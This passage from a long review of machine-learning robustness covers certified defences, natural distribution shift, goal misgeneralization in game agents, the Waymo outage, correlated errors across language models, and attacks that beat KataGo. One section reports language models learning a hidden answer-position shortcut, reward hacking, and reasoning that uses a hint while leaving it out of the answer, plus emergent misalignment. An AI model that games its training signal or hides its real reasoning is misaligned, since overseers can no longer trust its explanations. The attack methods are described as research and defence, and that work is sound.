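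Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture. This took 110 seconds per picture and left at most a 0.1% chance that a stated radius was wrong. Even if all the copies receive the same label, the method can certify a radius of only about 3.8 times σ. For everyday predictions, 100 copies are enough, but the method then declined to answer for 12% of pictures because no label was clearly the most common. An attacker could cause this deliberately by making two labels almost equally common.

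This sampling avoids the usual weakness of random tests because the defender draws the noise after the attacker has chosen the change δ, so the attacker cannot select the noise added to it.

*On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2021) proves a related limit for a classifier that adds noise once and returns the resulting label. An attack of length α can raise the classifier's average error rate by at most 2Φ(α / 2σ) − 1, whatever the underlying network. When α and σ are both 0.5, this limit is about 38 percentage points. The paper's networks achieved over 82% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures and a guaranteed 45% against attacks of length 0.5.

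These guarantees depend on how the change is measured. Subtracting 0.01 from every number in a 224 by 224 picture darkens it so slightly that the difference is barely visible, but the change has a length of about 3.9, which exceeds every radius in the table. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel usually produces a large change by this measure too. The smoothed classifier may handle both changes well, but the proof does not cover them. Researchers have since adapted smoothing to text, which requires a different measure of distance.

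### The dispute over tiny changes

All this work concerns what an attacker can do with changes too small for people to notice. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) object that hardly any attacker is limited to such changes. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need changes nobody could detect, and found no compelling example.

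Gilmer and colleagues want researchers to begin with what a plausible attacker can do and wants to achieve, and to drop the fixed limit on pixel changes where it doesn't fit. For example, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over the sign or knock it down without knowing any machine learning. A pirate who streams a boxing match can crop the picture heavily to evade copyright filters, because viewers don't mind. A spammer can design a new picture from scratch.

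In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) accept that such limits match real threats poorly, but they defend the tests on several grounds. One is that an attacker who searches for failures can find ones far too rare for random testing to catch, such as one case in a billion. If a powerful attacker can't make the system fail, that is strong evidence that chance won't either.

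The argument is stronger for systems that pass than for systems that fail. An attacker may find a change that random noise would produce with a probability of 1 in 10^32,690. A failure on such a change is no reason to expect failures under random noise, but it may be a reason to expect them under a structured change, such as the shift in brightness that makes the pixel-adding classifier fail.

Carlini and colleagues also argue that a system vulnerable to tiny changes will almost certainly be vulnerable to realistic attacks. This follows if a real attacker can also make the tiny changes, for example by uploading an edited file. It is less certain if the attacker can only put stickers on a road sign, because a camera may never register a precise pattern of pixel changes. In that case, one has to test the sticker attack itself.

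It is hard to show that a classifier passes such a test, because finding the true worst case is computationally intractable in general. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that later attacks showed to be weaker than reported. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend adaptive attackers, who study a defence and redesign their attack to defeat it. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that even then, the accuracy that remains under attack is only an upper limit on worst-case robustness.

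Progress on the standard tests has been slow. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) put the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a strong standard set of attacks at 73.71%. People also misread many of the attacked pictures that the network with that score got wrong, so some of the attacks had evidently changed what the picture appeared to show while staying within the limit on pixel changes. A perfect score may therefore be impossible, and the result supports Gilmer's complaint that these limits are a poor measure of what people see.

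The more recent debate has not changed this view. In *Position*, published at a major machine-learning conference in 2026, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe robustness to small, bounded changes as "largely unsolved". They regard it as necessary but not sufficient for robustness in general, and as a toy problem compared with securing a general-purpose language model.

### Pictures that nobody altered

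Pictures also vary naturally, with changes in camera, lighting and subject. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions to see whether robustness to artificial changes carries over to natural ones. The artificial conditions included noise, blur, simulated weather and deliberate attacks, while the natural ones used unedited pictures from new collections and from videos.

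A simple comparison of accuracy would be misleading, because a classifier that does better on ordinary pictures usually does better on new ones too. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a curve β to 78 standard classifiers, which gives the expected accuracy on the new pictures for each level of accuracy on the original test. A classifier's effective robustness is

ρ = accuracy on new pictures − β(accuracy on original pictures).

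Suppose one classifier's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on the new pictures, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still more accurate on the new pictures, but if the curve predicts 82% for a classifier that starts at 90%, the second's effective robustness is −6 points.

One of the natural tests was ImageNetV2, which other researchers had built by repeating ImageNet's original collection procedure. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 correlated at 0.24 with robustness to artificial corruptions and at −0.05 with robustness to attacks. A classifier's resistance to noise or attacks was therefore a poor predictor of how well it would handle a new set of ordinary photographs.

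Some natural shifts were exceptions. In one test, a classifier had to recognize an object in a video frame and in similar frames just before and after it, and was scored on the worst of these frames. Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video dataset and 4.9 on another. But they lost less accuracy when the frame changed because their overall accuracy was lower to begin with, and on the first dataset they were 8.5 points less accurate on the worst frames than comparable networks without this training.

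Adversarial training was more useful on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects. One adversarially trained network had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and was 5.7 points more accurate on these pictures than its normally trained counterpart. Robustness to artificial perturbations can therefore come with robustness to natural shift, depending on the shift.

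Larger and more varied training data helped most consistently, but even that was unreliable. One network trained on 300 million images lost 7.5 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2 instead of the expected 8.6, while another trained on the same images showed no gain.

Another dataset, ImageNet-A, consists of unedited natural photographs selected because a network called ResNet-50 misclassified them. Classifiers weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on these pictures. For stronger classifiers, each additional point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight more points on ImageNet-A. The pictures were hard mainly for networks like ResNet-50, so a fixed set of past failures is a poor substitute for an attacker who can choose new pictures for each system.

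All of these classifiers date from 2020 or earlier. Training on more varied data was the only measure that helped across several natural shifts, and current multimodal models, which process both pictures and text, train on far more varied data than these classifiers did. We therefore can't infer from the old figures how large the gaps are today. The distinction between robustness and general accuracy still matters, because a newer model may do better on every test and still lose at least as much accuracy under a shift as expected from its general accuracy.

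### Noise shaped like the disturbance

Most comparisons between independent and correlated disturbances also change their strength. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) added noise of equal total variance inside a network and changed only the noise's structure, to find out whether correlated noise during training and use would make the network more robust.

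Their main network was small and recognized clothes in greyscale pictures of 28 by 28 pixels. They first recorded how the values at one layer changed when they altered the input, for example by rotating it. From these changes they calculated a covariance matrix, which describes how much each value varies and which values vary together. They then added Gaussian noise with this covariance at the same layer and retrained the later layers on unaltered pictures.

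For comparison, they used noise that kept each value's own variance but removed the correlations, and noise that was independent and equally strong everywhere. They also retrained a network without noise. The table gives accuracy on altered pictures when the noise came from the same type of alteration as the test. The first two rows are deliberate attacks. AutoPGD follows the network's gradients, while Square attack searches without access to its internals.

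| Alteration | Correlated noise | Separate variances | Equal independent noise | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD | 33% | 8% | 4% | 0% |
| Square attack | 75% | 71% | 59% | 6% |
| Rotation | 63% | 31% | 30% | 28% |
| Motion blur | 64% | 29% | 29% | 30% |
| Black square over part of the picture | 78% | 48% | 44% | 46% |
| Elastic distortion | 77% | 79% | 79% | 79% |

Independent noise gave almost no protection against rotation or motion blur, while correlated noise of the same strength more than doubled accuracy. A rotation changes many internal values in a coordinated way, and the retrained layers learned to ignore that combination of changes. Against Square attack, most of the benefit came from having some noise. No kind of noise helped against elastic distortion.

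Protection against one natural change mostly did not transfer to others, so the designer has to know which change to expect. Noise based on motion blur did little against rotation, and vice versa. Protection did transfer between a few similar changes, such as snow and increased brightness.

Noise based on one attack, by contrast, worked about equally well against other attacks that used the network's gradients. Noise based on Gaussian changes to the input worked almost as well, and slightly better when the attacks were strong. At a high attack strength, accuracy under AutoPGD was 33% with noise based on Gaussian changes and 25% with noise based on AutoPGD. This fits Ford and colleagues' argument that errors under noise and under attack have a common source.

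Adversarial training still protected better against attacks than correlated noise did. In one comparison, an adversarially trained network kept 74% accuracy, while the network with correlated noise kept 57%. Strong noise also reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures. The attacks came from a standard toolbox, so an attacker who designed a method for this defence might reduce accuracy further.

Preble and colleagues found that correlated noise also helped a small vision transformer, a more modern type of network, resist attacks, but they did not test natural changes or transfer on that network. Their results do not show whether correlated noise would help a large multimodal model, which may already have seen many rotated and blurred pictures in training.

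## A game agent and a robotaxi fleet under correlated change

Preble and colleagues could protect an image classifier against rotation or blur by adding noise with the right correlations, but only if they knew which change to prepare for. When nobody knows, the usual answer is to train on varied examples. Even without an attacker, this can still fail if two features always occur together in the examples and later occur separately. Groups of systems have a related problem that can also arise without an attacker. A company may plan for its cars to need help one at a time, and then a single event makes them all need it at once.

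### A coin that always lay at the end

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game for measuring how well agents cope with levels they have never seen. The agent starts at the far left and has to reach a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills it. A program generates each level from a random seed, so there are practically unlimited levels. Agents that trained on enough of them learned to play almost perfectly.

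Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 random levels for 200 million steps. In these levels, a coin was the only source of reward, and it always lay at the right end, next to a wall. In the test levels, the coin lay in a random place the agent could reach.

The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent under new conditions keeps its skill but pursues a proxy instead of the goal its training rewarded. The proxy and the intended goal coincide in training.

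In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, only slightly more often than a simple program that ignored the screen and kept moving or jumping to the right. That program got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often on the way. With so many levels, the gap of 3.6 percentage points is too large to be chance. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent's better record at avoiding monsters and traps may explain it. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in plain view behind it.

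Langosco and colleagues used a similar control, counting how often an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident. Their agent missed the real coin somewhat less often than the invisible coin, so it may not have been entirely indifferent to the real one. The two studies scored the game differently, so their rates are not comparable.

"Move right" and "go to the wall" are both proxies that fit the training levels equally well. To find out which one the agent had learned, Langosco and colleagues let it pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going every time. The training method also produces a second network, the critic, which estimates future reward. Its estimate was highest just before the wall, and a coin's presence made no clear difference. The two networks had therefore learned different proxies from the same levels.

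When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, agents ran past it far less often in the test, and even less often as that share grew. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar result for a milder change. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each level could later find coins anywhere.

In a less forgiving game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, and it went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When they let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner, the agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

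### Why more levels of the same kind do not help

Random levels vary in many ways, but if the coin is always at the end, none of them shows which of the two goals is right. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly on such a level gets the full reward, so training on these levels, however many there are, does not steer it away from the proxy.

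Suppose an observer initially considers "reach the coin" and "reach the end" equally likely to be the rewarded goal. Each training level produces the same result under both hypotheses, so its likelihood ratio is 1. After n levels the combined ratio is 1^n = 1, and the observer is as unsure as before.

What the agent learns then depends on its inductive biases, the solutions its network and training method find most easily. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal if the proxy relies on simpler features or brings reward more often. In one of their tests, an agent that had learned to find a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. Training had never rewarded either colour or shape over the other. The agent chose the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials.

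The random variation was still useful because it taught the agent to handle new arrangements of obstacles. Langosco and colleagues consider such variety a precondition for goal misgeneralization. An agent that has seen only a few levels tends to memorize sequences of moves and then fails through incompetence when something changes. A test on new levels of the usual kind would correctly show that the CoinRun agent's skill was robust, but it could not show which goal the agent was pursuing.

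As with the natural shifts in photographs, nobody searched for the most harmful coin positions, but the researchers chose which correlation to break because they suspected that the agent depended on it. A tester who didn't suspect this could vary the obstacles indefinitely and never find the problem.

### When the revealing levels are rare

Training can still produce an agent that pursues the proxy even if some levels separate the two goals. Suppose a share α of the training levels separates them, and the total reward on any level lies between 0 and 1. An agent that pursues the proxy loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the rest, so it loses at most α on average. In practice, training stops within some ε of the best possible average. If α is no larger than ε, training can stop at a policy that pursues the proxy.

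The loss can become large when such levels are common in deployment. If they make up a share β of deployment, and pursuing the proxy can lose more than C on each, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that some policy that passes in training loses more than βC in deployment. With α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 1 and C = 0.5, a policy can lose at most 1% of the possible reward in training and more than half of it in deployment. This outcome is possible, but the theorem does not show that training will produce it.

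Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents on three maze games and varied α from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. When levels were drawn at random, the agents kept pursuing the proxy until α reached about 10% in two of the games and about 1% in the third. So the 2% that was enough in CoinRun is not enough in every game.

The paper's remedy is to choose training levels by regret, which is the best possible reward on a level minus the reward the agent gets. An agent that always runs to the corner has high regret on the rare levels where the cheese is elsewhere. A program keeps the high-regret levels and trains the agent on them again, so these rare levels become more common in training. In the cheese game, this worked with α at 1%, where random sampling had failed.

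Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a worst-case result for an idealized version of this method. If an agent's regret is within ε of the lowest achievable against an adversary who picks the worst levels, its reward is within ε of the best possible on every distribution of levels. Training an agent on disturbances selected for their harmful effect can therefore help prepare it for changes that arise without an adversary.

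The practical versions fall short of that ideal. The best one calculated the highest possible reward on each level exactly, and it worked at every positive α in the experiments, but most real tasks don't allow that calculation. When the program had to estimate the highest reward from the agent's own attempts in a game with keys and chests, its choices were misleading, and the agent did worse than with random levels. If no training level separates the goals, the program can't select one unless it can also create one by editing levels. The method also needs a reward that is correct in the rare cases.

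Armstrong and colleagues used outside information to decide which goal the CoinRun agent should pursue. Their method, ACE, produced two hypotheses about the true goal from brief observations of the agent in 50 of the changed levels, without any reward. A person looked at an example of each and chose one. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that tried to satisfy both hypotheses, with no human choice between them, got it in 65.42%. Both results were clearly better than the 55.50% for the program that only moved right, but ACE is proprietary and was tested here on a single game.

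### What an agent must know to handle every shift

Moving a coin is one of many shifts an agent might face. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) asked what an agent must have learned if it can handle a very large set of shifts. They describe the world as a causal network, in which arrows run from causes to effects and each variable has a probability distribution given its direct causes. The agent observes some of the variables, makes one decision and receives a utility.

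The shifts are local interventions, which change a variable by a rule that does not depend on the others, such as fixing a patient's temperature at 39 degrees or moving an object two steps to the left. The set also includes every mixture of these interventions, and therefore independent noise on one variable.

By the theorem, if an agent's expected utility is within δ of the best possible under all these shifts, its decisions alone are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal network of everything that influences the utility. The reconstruction is exact if δ is zero. For small δ, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and weak causal links may be missing.

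A simplified example shows the idea of the proof. A doctor gains 1 point for treating an ill patient, loses 1 for treating a healthy one, and gets 0 for leaving a patient alone. We tell the doctor that a random fraction p of the patients has just caught the disease, and we raise p until the doctor starts treating everyone. If q is the usual share of ill patients, the share is now p + (1 − p)q, and treating everyone scores better than treating no one once this exceeds one half. An ideal doctor who switches at p = 0.375 must be using q = 0.2, because 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5.

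Next we give every patient a fever artificially and repeat the procedure. The doctor will switch at a lower p if fever helps to cause the disease, and at the same p if fever is only a symptom. We can therefore infer the direction of cause and effect, as well as the probabilities, from the doctor's decisions. We can infer less if the doctor is not ideal. With a permitted regret of 0.1, the doctor may switch when anywhere from 45% to 55% of patients are ill, so from a switch at p = 0.375 we can conclude only that q is between 12% and 28%.

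The theorem has several conditions:

- The decision must not change anything in the world that then affects the utility. Classifying an image meets this condition, but playing a game usually doesn't.
- At least one change in the world's probabilities must change the best decision. Otherwise the agent could ignore the world altogether.
- The set of shifts must cover all the relevant variables, including those the agent cannot observe.
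- The result holds for "almost all" networks. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes how widely an outcome varies but not its average.

The agent in the theorem also knows which shift has occurred. This makes the result stronger, because an agent that has to work out the shift for itself still needs everything this easier task requires.

The theorem's first condition excludes CoinRun, because each move in the game affects what happens next. Richens and Everitt expect that the theorem can be extended. *General agents contain world models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for agents that can pursue many goals. It also proves that an optimal agent concerned only with the immediate result needs no model of how its actions change the world.

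"Learning a causal model" here means that the agent's decisions contain the same information as a causal model. Neither result shows how a network stores what it has learned. Passing a few robustness tests doesn't establish that an agent has learned a causal model in this sense, because the theorem assumes success on an enormous set of shifts.

The theorem's most useful lesson for CoinRun, which Richens and Everitt point out, is that an agent cannot learn a causal model if its training data fit more than one. In the game, touching the coin causes the reward, but if the agent always touches the coin and reaches the wall together in training, the data also fit a model in which reaching the wall causes it. A more capable agent would face the same ambiguity, and could resolve it only with other data or a bias that happened to favor the coin.

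### The same ambiguity in language models

Language models can also learn a proxy from correct labels. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes models trained on multiple-choice questions whose right answer was always option A. The models learned to choose by position, and this behaviour carried over to kinds of questions not included in the training. Every label was correct, so checking the labels would not have exposed the problem. On questions with four options, a model that always picks A scores 100% in such training and about 25% once the answers are shuffled.

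The models' explanations may not reveal it either. The same paper describes a 2023 experiment that put the pattern in a prompt's worked examples instead of the training data. The models argued for A without mentioning the pattern, and accuracy dropped by up to 36%. The paper also cites Young (2026) on reasoning models that followed misleading hints. In 55.4% of those cases, the model acknowledged the hint in its preliminary reasoning but not in its answer.

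*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) relates goal misgeneralization to emergent misalignment, in which a model further trained on narrow material, such as harmful advice, starts to behave badly on unrelated tasks. The two are only partly alike, because the CoinRun agent was rewarded for the right behaviour, whereas harmful advice is bad from the start. But in both cases the narrow training data fit more than one rule. Every example of harmful advice on one subject fits both "give bad advice on this subject" and "give bad advice", which differ only on subjects outside the data.

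### One dark traffic light, and thousands

When copies of a system respond in correlated ways, a response that is sensible for one copy can make the whole group fail. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. A car may also request confirmation from a person in a remote office that it is safe to go.

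The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day. A Waymo manager told a city hearing in March 2026, covered by The Voice of San Francisco, that the cars had few difficulties early in the outage. By evening, more cars were reaching dark lights and sending requests for confirmation. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. The requests piled up, and cars stood at junctions waiting for a reply.

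Waymo later reported 1,593 stops in the affected area during the peak of the outage. Under the state's definition, a stop lasts at least two minutes and the car cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, puts manual retrievals at 63 or more.

SFCTA also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure appears to count stops instead of cars. According to The Voice of San Francisco, just over 800 cars entered the area between noon and 11 p.m., so 1,500 stops would be about two per car.

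At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it in most areas the next day. The full effect on emergency services is unknown. SFMTA, the city's transport agency, told the state that it could not give a comprehensive picture from its records.

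The power cut was a common cause that put many cars in the same situation. The shared office then linked them more closely, because each new request lengthened the wait for the other cars. Suppose 70 assistants are on duty and each handles one request a minute. If 80 requests keep arriving each minute, 150 are waiting after 15 minutes, and a new request waits more than two minutes, long enough to count as a stop under the state's definition.

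Shared streets were a third link between the cars. According to a comment from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, some robotaxis were blocking others. To clear such a jam, someone may have to move particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car as independent.

Human drivers faced the same dark traffic lights, and Waymo attributes the city's gridlock mainly to the outage itself. But unlike Waymo's cars, human drivers do not depend on one office for confirmation. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and the company says they worked well in smaller outages. Those outages did not test what would happen when hundreds of cars needed the same help for hours.

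### A thousand cars

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars and each needs help with probability 0.001 in any given hour, so the fleet averages one request an hour. If the cars need help independently, the probability of k requests in an hour is close to e^−1 / k!, and more than five requests arrive in about 0.06% of hours, or roughly once in ten weeks.

Now suppose the cars need help only during a power cut, which occurs with probability 0.001 in any hour and affects all of them. Each car still needs help with probability 0.001 in any hour, and the average is still one request an hour. But the requests arrive 1,000 at a time, about once every six weeks.

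An office that can handle five requests an hour keeps up in 99.94% of hours with the independent fleet and 99.9% with the correlated one, so the two fleets are almost equally robust by survival rate. But in the hours when requests exceed the office's capacity, the independent fleet usually exceeds it by one request, while the correlated fleet exceeds it by 995.

A test of individual cars cannot tell the two fleets apart, because each car has the same record in both. Even a test of pairs may miss a correlation that matters for the whole fleet. If N cars each need help with probability p, and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of the number of requests is

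Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

With 1,000 cars and a correlation of only 0.01 between them, the variance is about eleven times as large as with independent cars. As with McCann's permanent faults, this increase can't be inferred from the failure rate of a single part at a single moment.

### Changes by Waymo and the state

Waymo's main remedy was to inform its cars of the common cause. In ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), Waymo product manager Chinmay Jain explains that the company can now tell the whole fleet about a regional outage, so the cars don't need to contact remote assistance at dark traffic lights. According to SFCTA, Waymo also gave its hotline staff more training and set up a system for handling the most urgent problems first. Waymo declined to disclose the ratio of remote staff to cars or say when it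 would have more capacity.

The message to the fleet prevents the surge in requests, whereas extra staff could only absorb it. But if the message is wrong or arrives late, every car that now relies on it will be affected at once. Waymo's published account does not suggest that this has happened, but testing one car at one dark traffic light would not rule out the possibility.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and Public Utilities Commission issue robotaxi permits, and the city cannot regulate the cars. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo refused to say how many cars had stalled at a commission conference in January 2026, calling the number a trade secret. The figure of 1,593 stops became public later.

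The DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. Their emergency provisions start on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, and local emergency officials can send electronic instructions to clear an area. A hotline that meets the 30-second limit in an ordinary week could still fail in a blackout, when many calls arrive at once, so the rule's value depends on how companies prepare for such surges.

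Three days after the provisions took effect, Waymo cars were again part of a traffic jam, during the city's Fourth of July celebrations, which drew more than 100,000 visitors. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) describes a letter from Mayor Daniel Lurie to the state's transportation secretary. Lurie cited reports that the manual overrides for public safety staff had not worked as designed. He asked for a working override and for proof that robotaxi systems can handle large-scale incidents.

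Such proof would have to cover the fleet, not just the car. After the blackout, Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, had made a similar demand in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), arguing that a company that handles a blackout badly should have to show that it can handle an earthquake. The July jam supports his point, since a fix for dark traffic lights does little about crowds.

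In November 2026 the DMV ordered Waymo off California's freeways, calling its driving there an "imminent hazard". The company linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). The cause was unrelated to the blackout, but the order again affected the whole fleet. When cars share software, a fault seen in a few of them may be present in all.

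### Different models, same mistakes

Combining different systems can protect against shared faults if the systems fail on different cases. If 15 language models each answered 80% of questions correctly and made their errors independently, a majority of them would be right on about 99.6% of questions.

Actual models fall far short of this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put multiple-choice questions to 15 models. The majority answer was correct on 84.3% of them, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the vote did not always select that answer. Among the models that got a question wrong, 87% on average chose the same wrong option.

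The pattern extends beyond Colombian law. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models in three datasets, covering 349, 71 and 20 models, and found substantial agreement even when both models in a pair were wrong. Shared components are an obvious source of some of this agreement. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of which builds on the other's language model, gave the same answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. But a Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of their shared errors, and the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Buying models from two companies therefore doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent.

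More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors. If this continues as models improve, failures will become rarer but a backup model will be less likely to catch them.

Some of the agreement between models may come from mistakes in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, in a benchmark of more than 12,000, that all 37 models got wrong. If the models had chosen randomly among the nine wrong options for each question, the most popular one would have attracted about 23% of them. On one question all 37 chose the same wrong option, and on six others 36 of them did. The probability that independent random choices would all match on a given question is about 1 in 10^34. A shared misconception could explain the agreement, but so could a mistake in the answer key, because models that all knew the right answer would then appear to make the same error. Accurate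 models would be especially likely to agree in such cases, which may account for part of the link between accuracy and correlation.

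## A Go program and an AI shopkeeper under pressure from opponents

An opponent has an aim and can adjust each attempt after seeing how the system responds, whereas nobody intended to fill San Francisco's junctions with stalled robotaxis or to make language models share mistakes. KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than any human, lost almost every game to an attacker that amateurs can beat. A language model that ran a small office shop had similar trouble with customers who enjoyed testing it.

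### How KataGo learns from itself

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19 points. A player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) explains how the program KataGo learned the game by playing against itself, without any human games.

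The Go program's neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each next move and an estimate of who will win. A search uses these numbers to explore likely continuations and pick a move. The number of visits measures how much searching it does. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities move closer to the search's choices and its estimates move closer to the actual results. The improved network guides a better search in later games.

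Wu added randomness to these games in several places:

- Before each full search, KataGo mixes random numbers η into the network's move probabilities, so that P = 0.75 · P_network + 0.25 · η.
- On a full-sized board, KataGo draws the first 14 or so moves at random, in proportion to the network's own probabilities.
- The board size, some of the rules and the points that compensate White for moving second vary from game to game. In about 5% of games, Black can get extra free moves.
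- In 2.5% of positions, KataGo also tries a randomly drawn alternative move. About one in twenty of these draws ignores the network's preferences entirely, which works out at one position in 800.

Most of the noise in the moves affects one move at a time and favours moves the network already rates highly. Wu wanted KataGo to cope with unusual rules, handicap games and amateurs' mistakes, and expected only a limited effect on its strength.

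Noise of this kind almost never produces a long, coherent and strange plan. If a plan takes 30 moves and the noise produces each of them with a probability of 1 in 20, the whole plan would come up about once in 10^39 attempts. An opponent who knows the plan can try it in every game.

### An attacker that amateurs can beat

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to exploit a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could affect the board only by making one legal move per turn, like any other opponent. It could also feed any position into KataGo's network and read the output, but it had no access to the network's weights.

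Other researchers had attacked KataGo by adding two extra moves to the board. Wang and colleagues, whose own attacker had to win by playing the game, object that anyone who can force moves on an opponent has easier ways to win, such as making it resign.

The attacker's network started with random weights. When the attacker searched, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas a program in self-play would use its own network. The attacker's network learned only from the attacker's moves, since the aim was to exploit KataGo, not to imitate it. Wang and colleagues trained it first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against the strongest version with increasing amounts of search.

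The first attacker exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It got KataGo to pass while the attacker was ahead on points, and won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search. Training it took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games in the next test.

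They repeated the training against this repaired KataGo and got an attacker with a completely different plan. It lures KataGo into building a large group of stones that closes into a ring, then captures the whole ring. Training this cyclic attacker took about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. It also beat the unrepaired KataGo:

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
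|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. More search clearly helped, but 10 million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. With only 50 games, the true win rate at that level could be from about 58% to 84%.

In most of the games KataGo lost, its estimated chance of winning stayed above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed just one move before the capture.

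The attacker beats KataGo and KataGo beats human amateurs, but amateurs beat the attacker, so the attacker did not win by becoming a better Go player. Odd play alone was not enough either. Wang and colleagues tried several simple hand-written strategies, and none worked well against the repaired KataGo, although one won almost half its games as White against the unrepaired version.

People can copy the attacker's plan. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. The attacking program did worse against Go programs it had not trained on, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Other people have since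 used the cyclic plan to beat several top programs, so an attacker can learn a weakness on an open program and exploit it in a closed one.

### Three defences and newly trained attackers

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the cyclic attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new network, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

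In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later KataGo networks, which had more than twice as much of this training, and built two further defences.

One was an arms race of nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker until its results stopped improving, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. Games against the attacker made up 18% of KataGo's training, and the rest was self-play.

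The other defence used a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes a board through small neighbourhoods. Its developer had suggested that such a network evaluates locally whether a group of stones is safe, and that this fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

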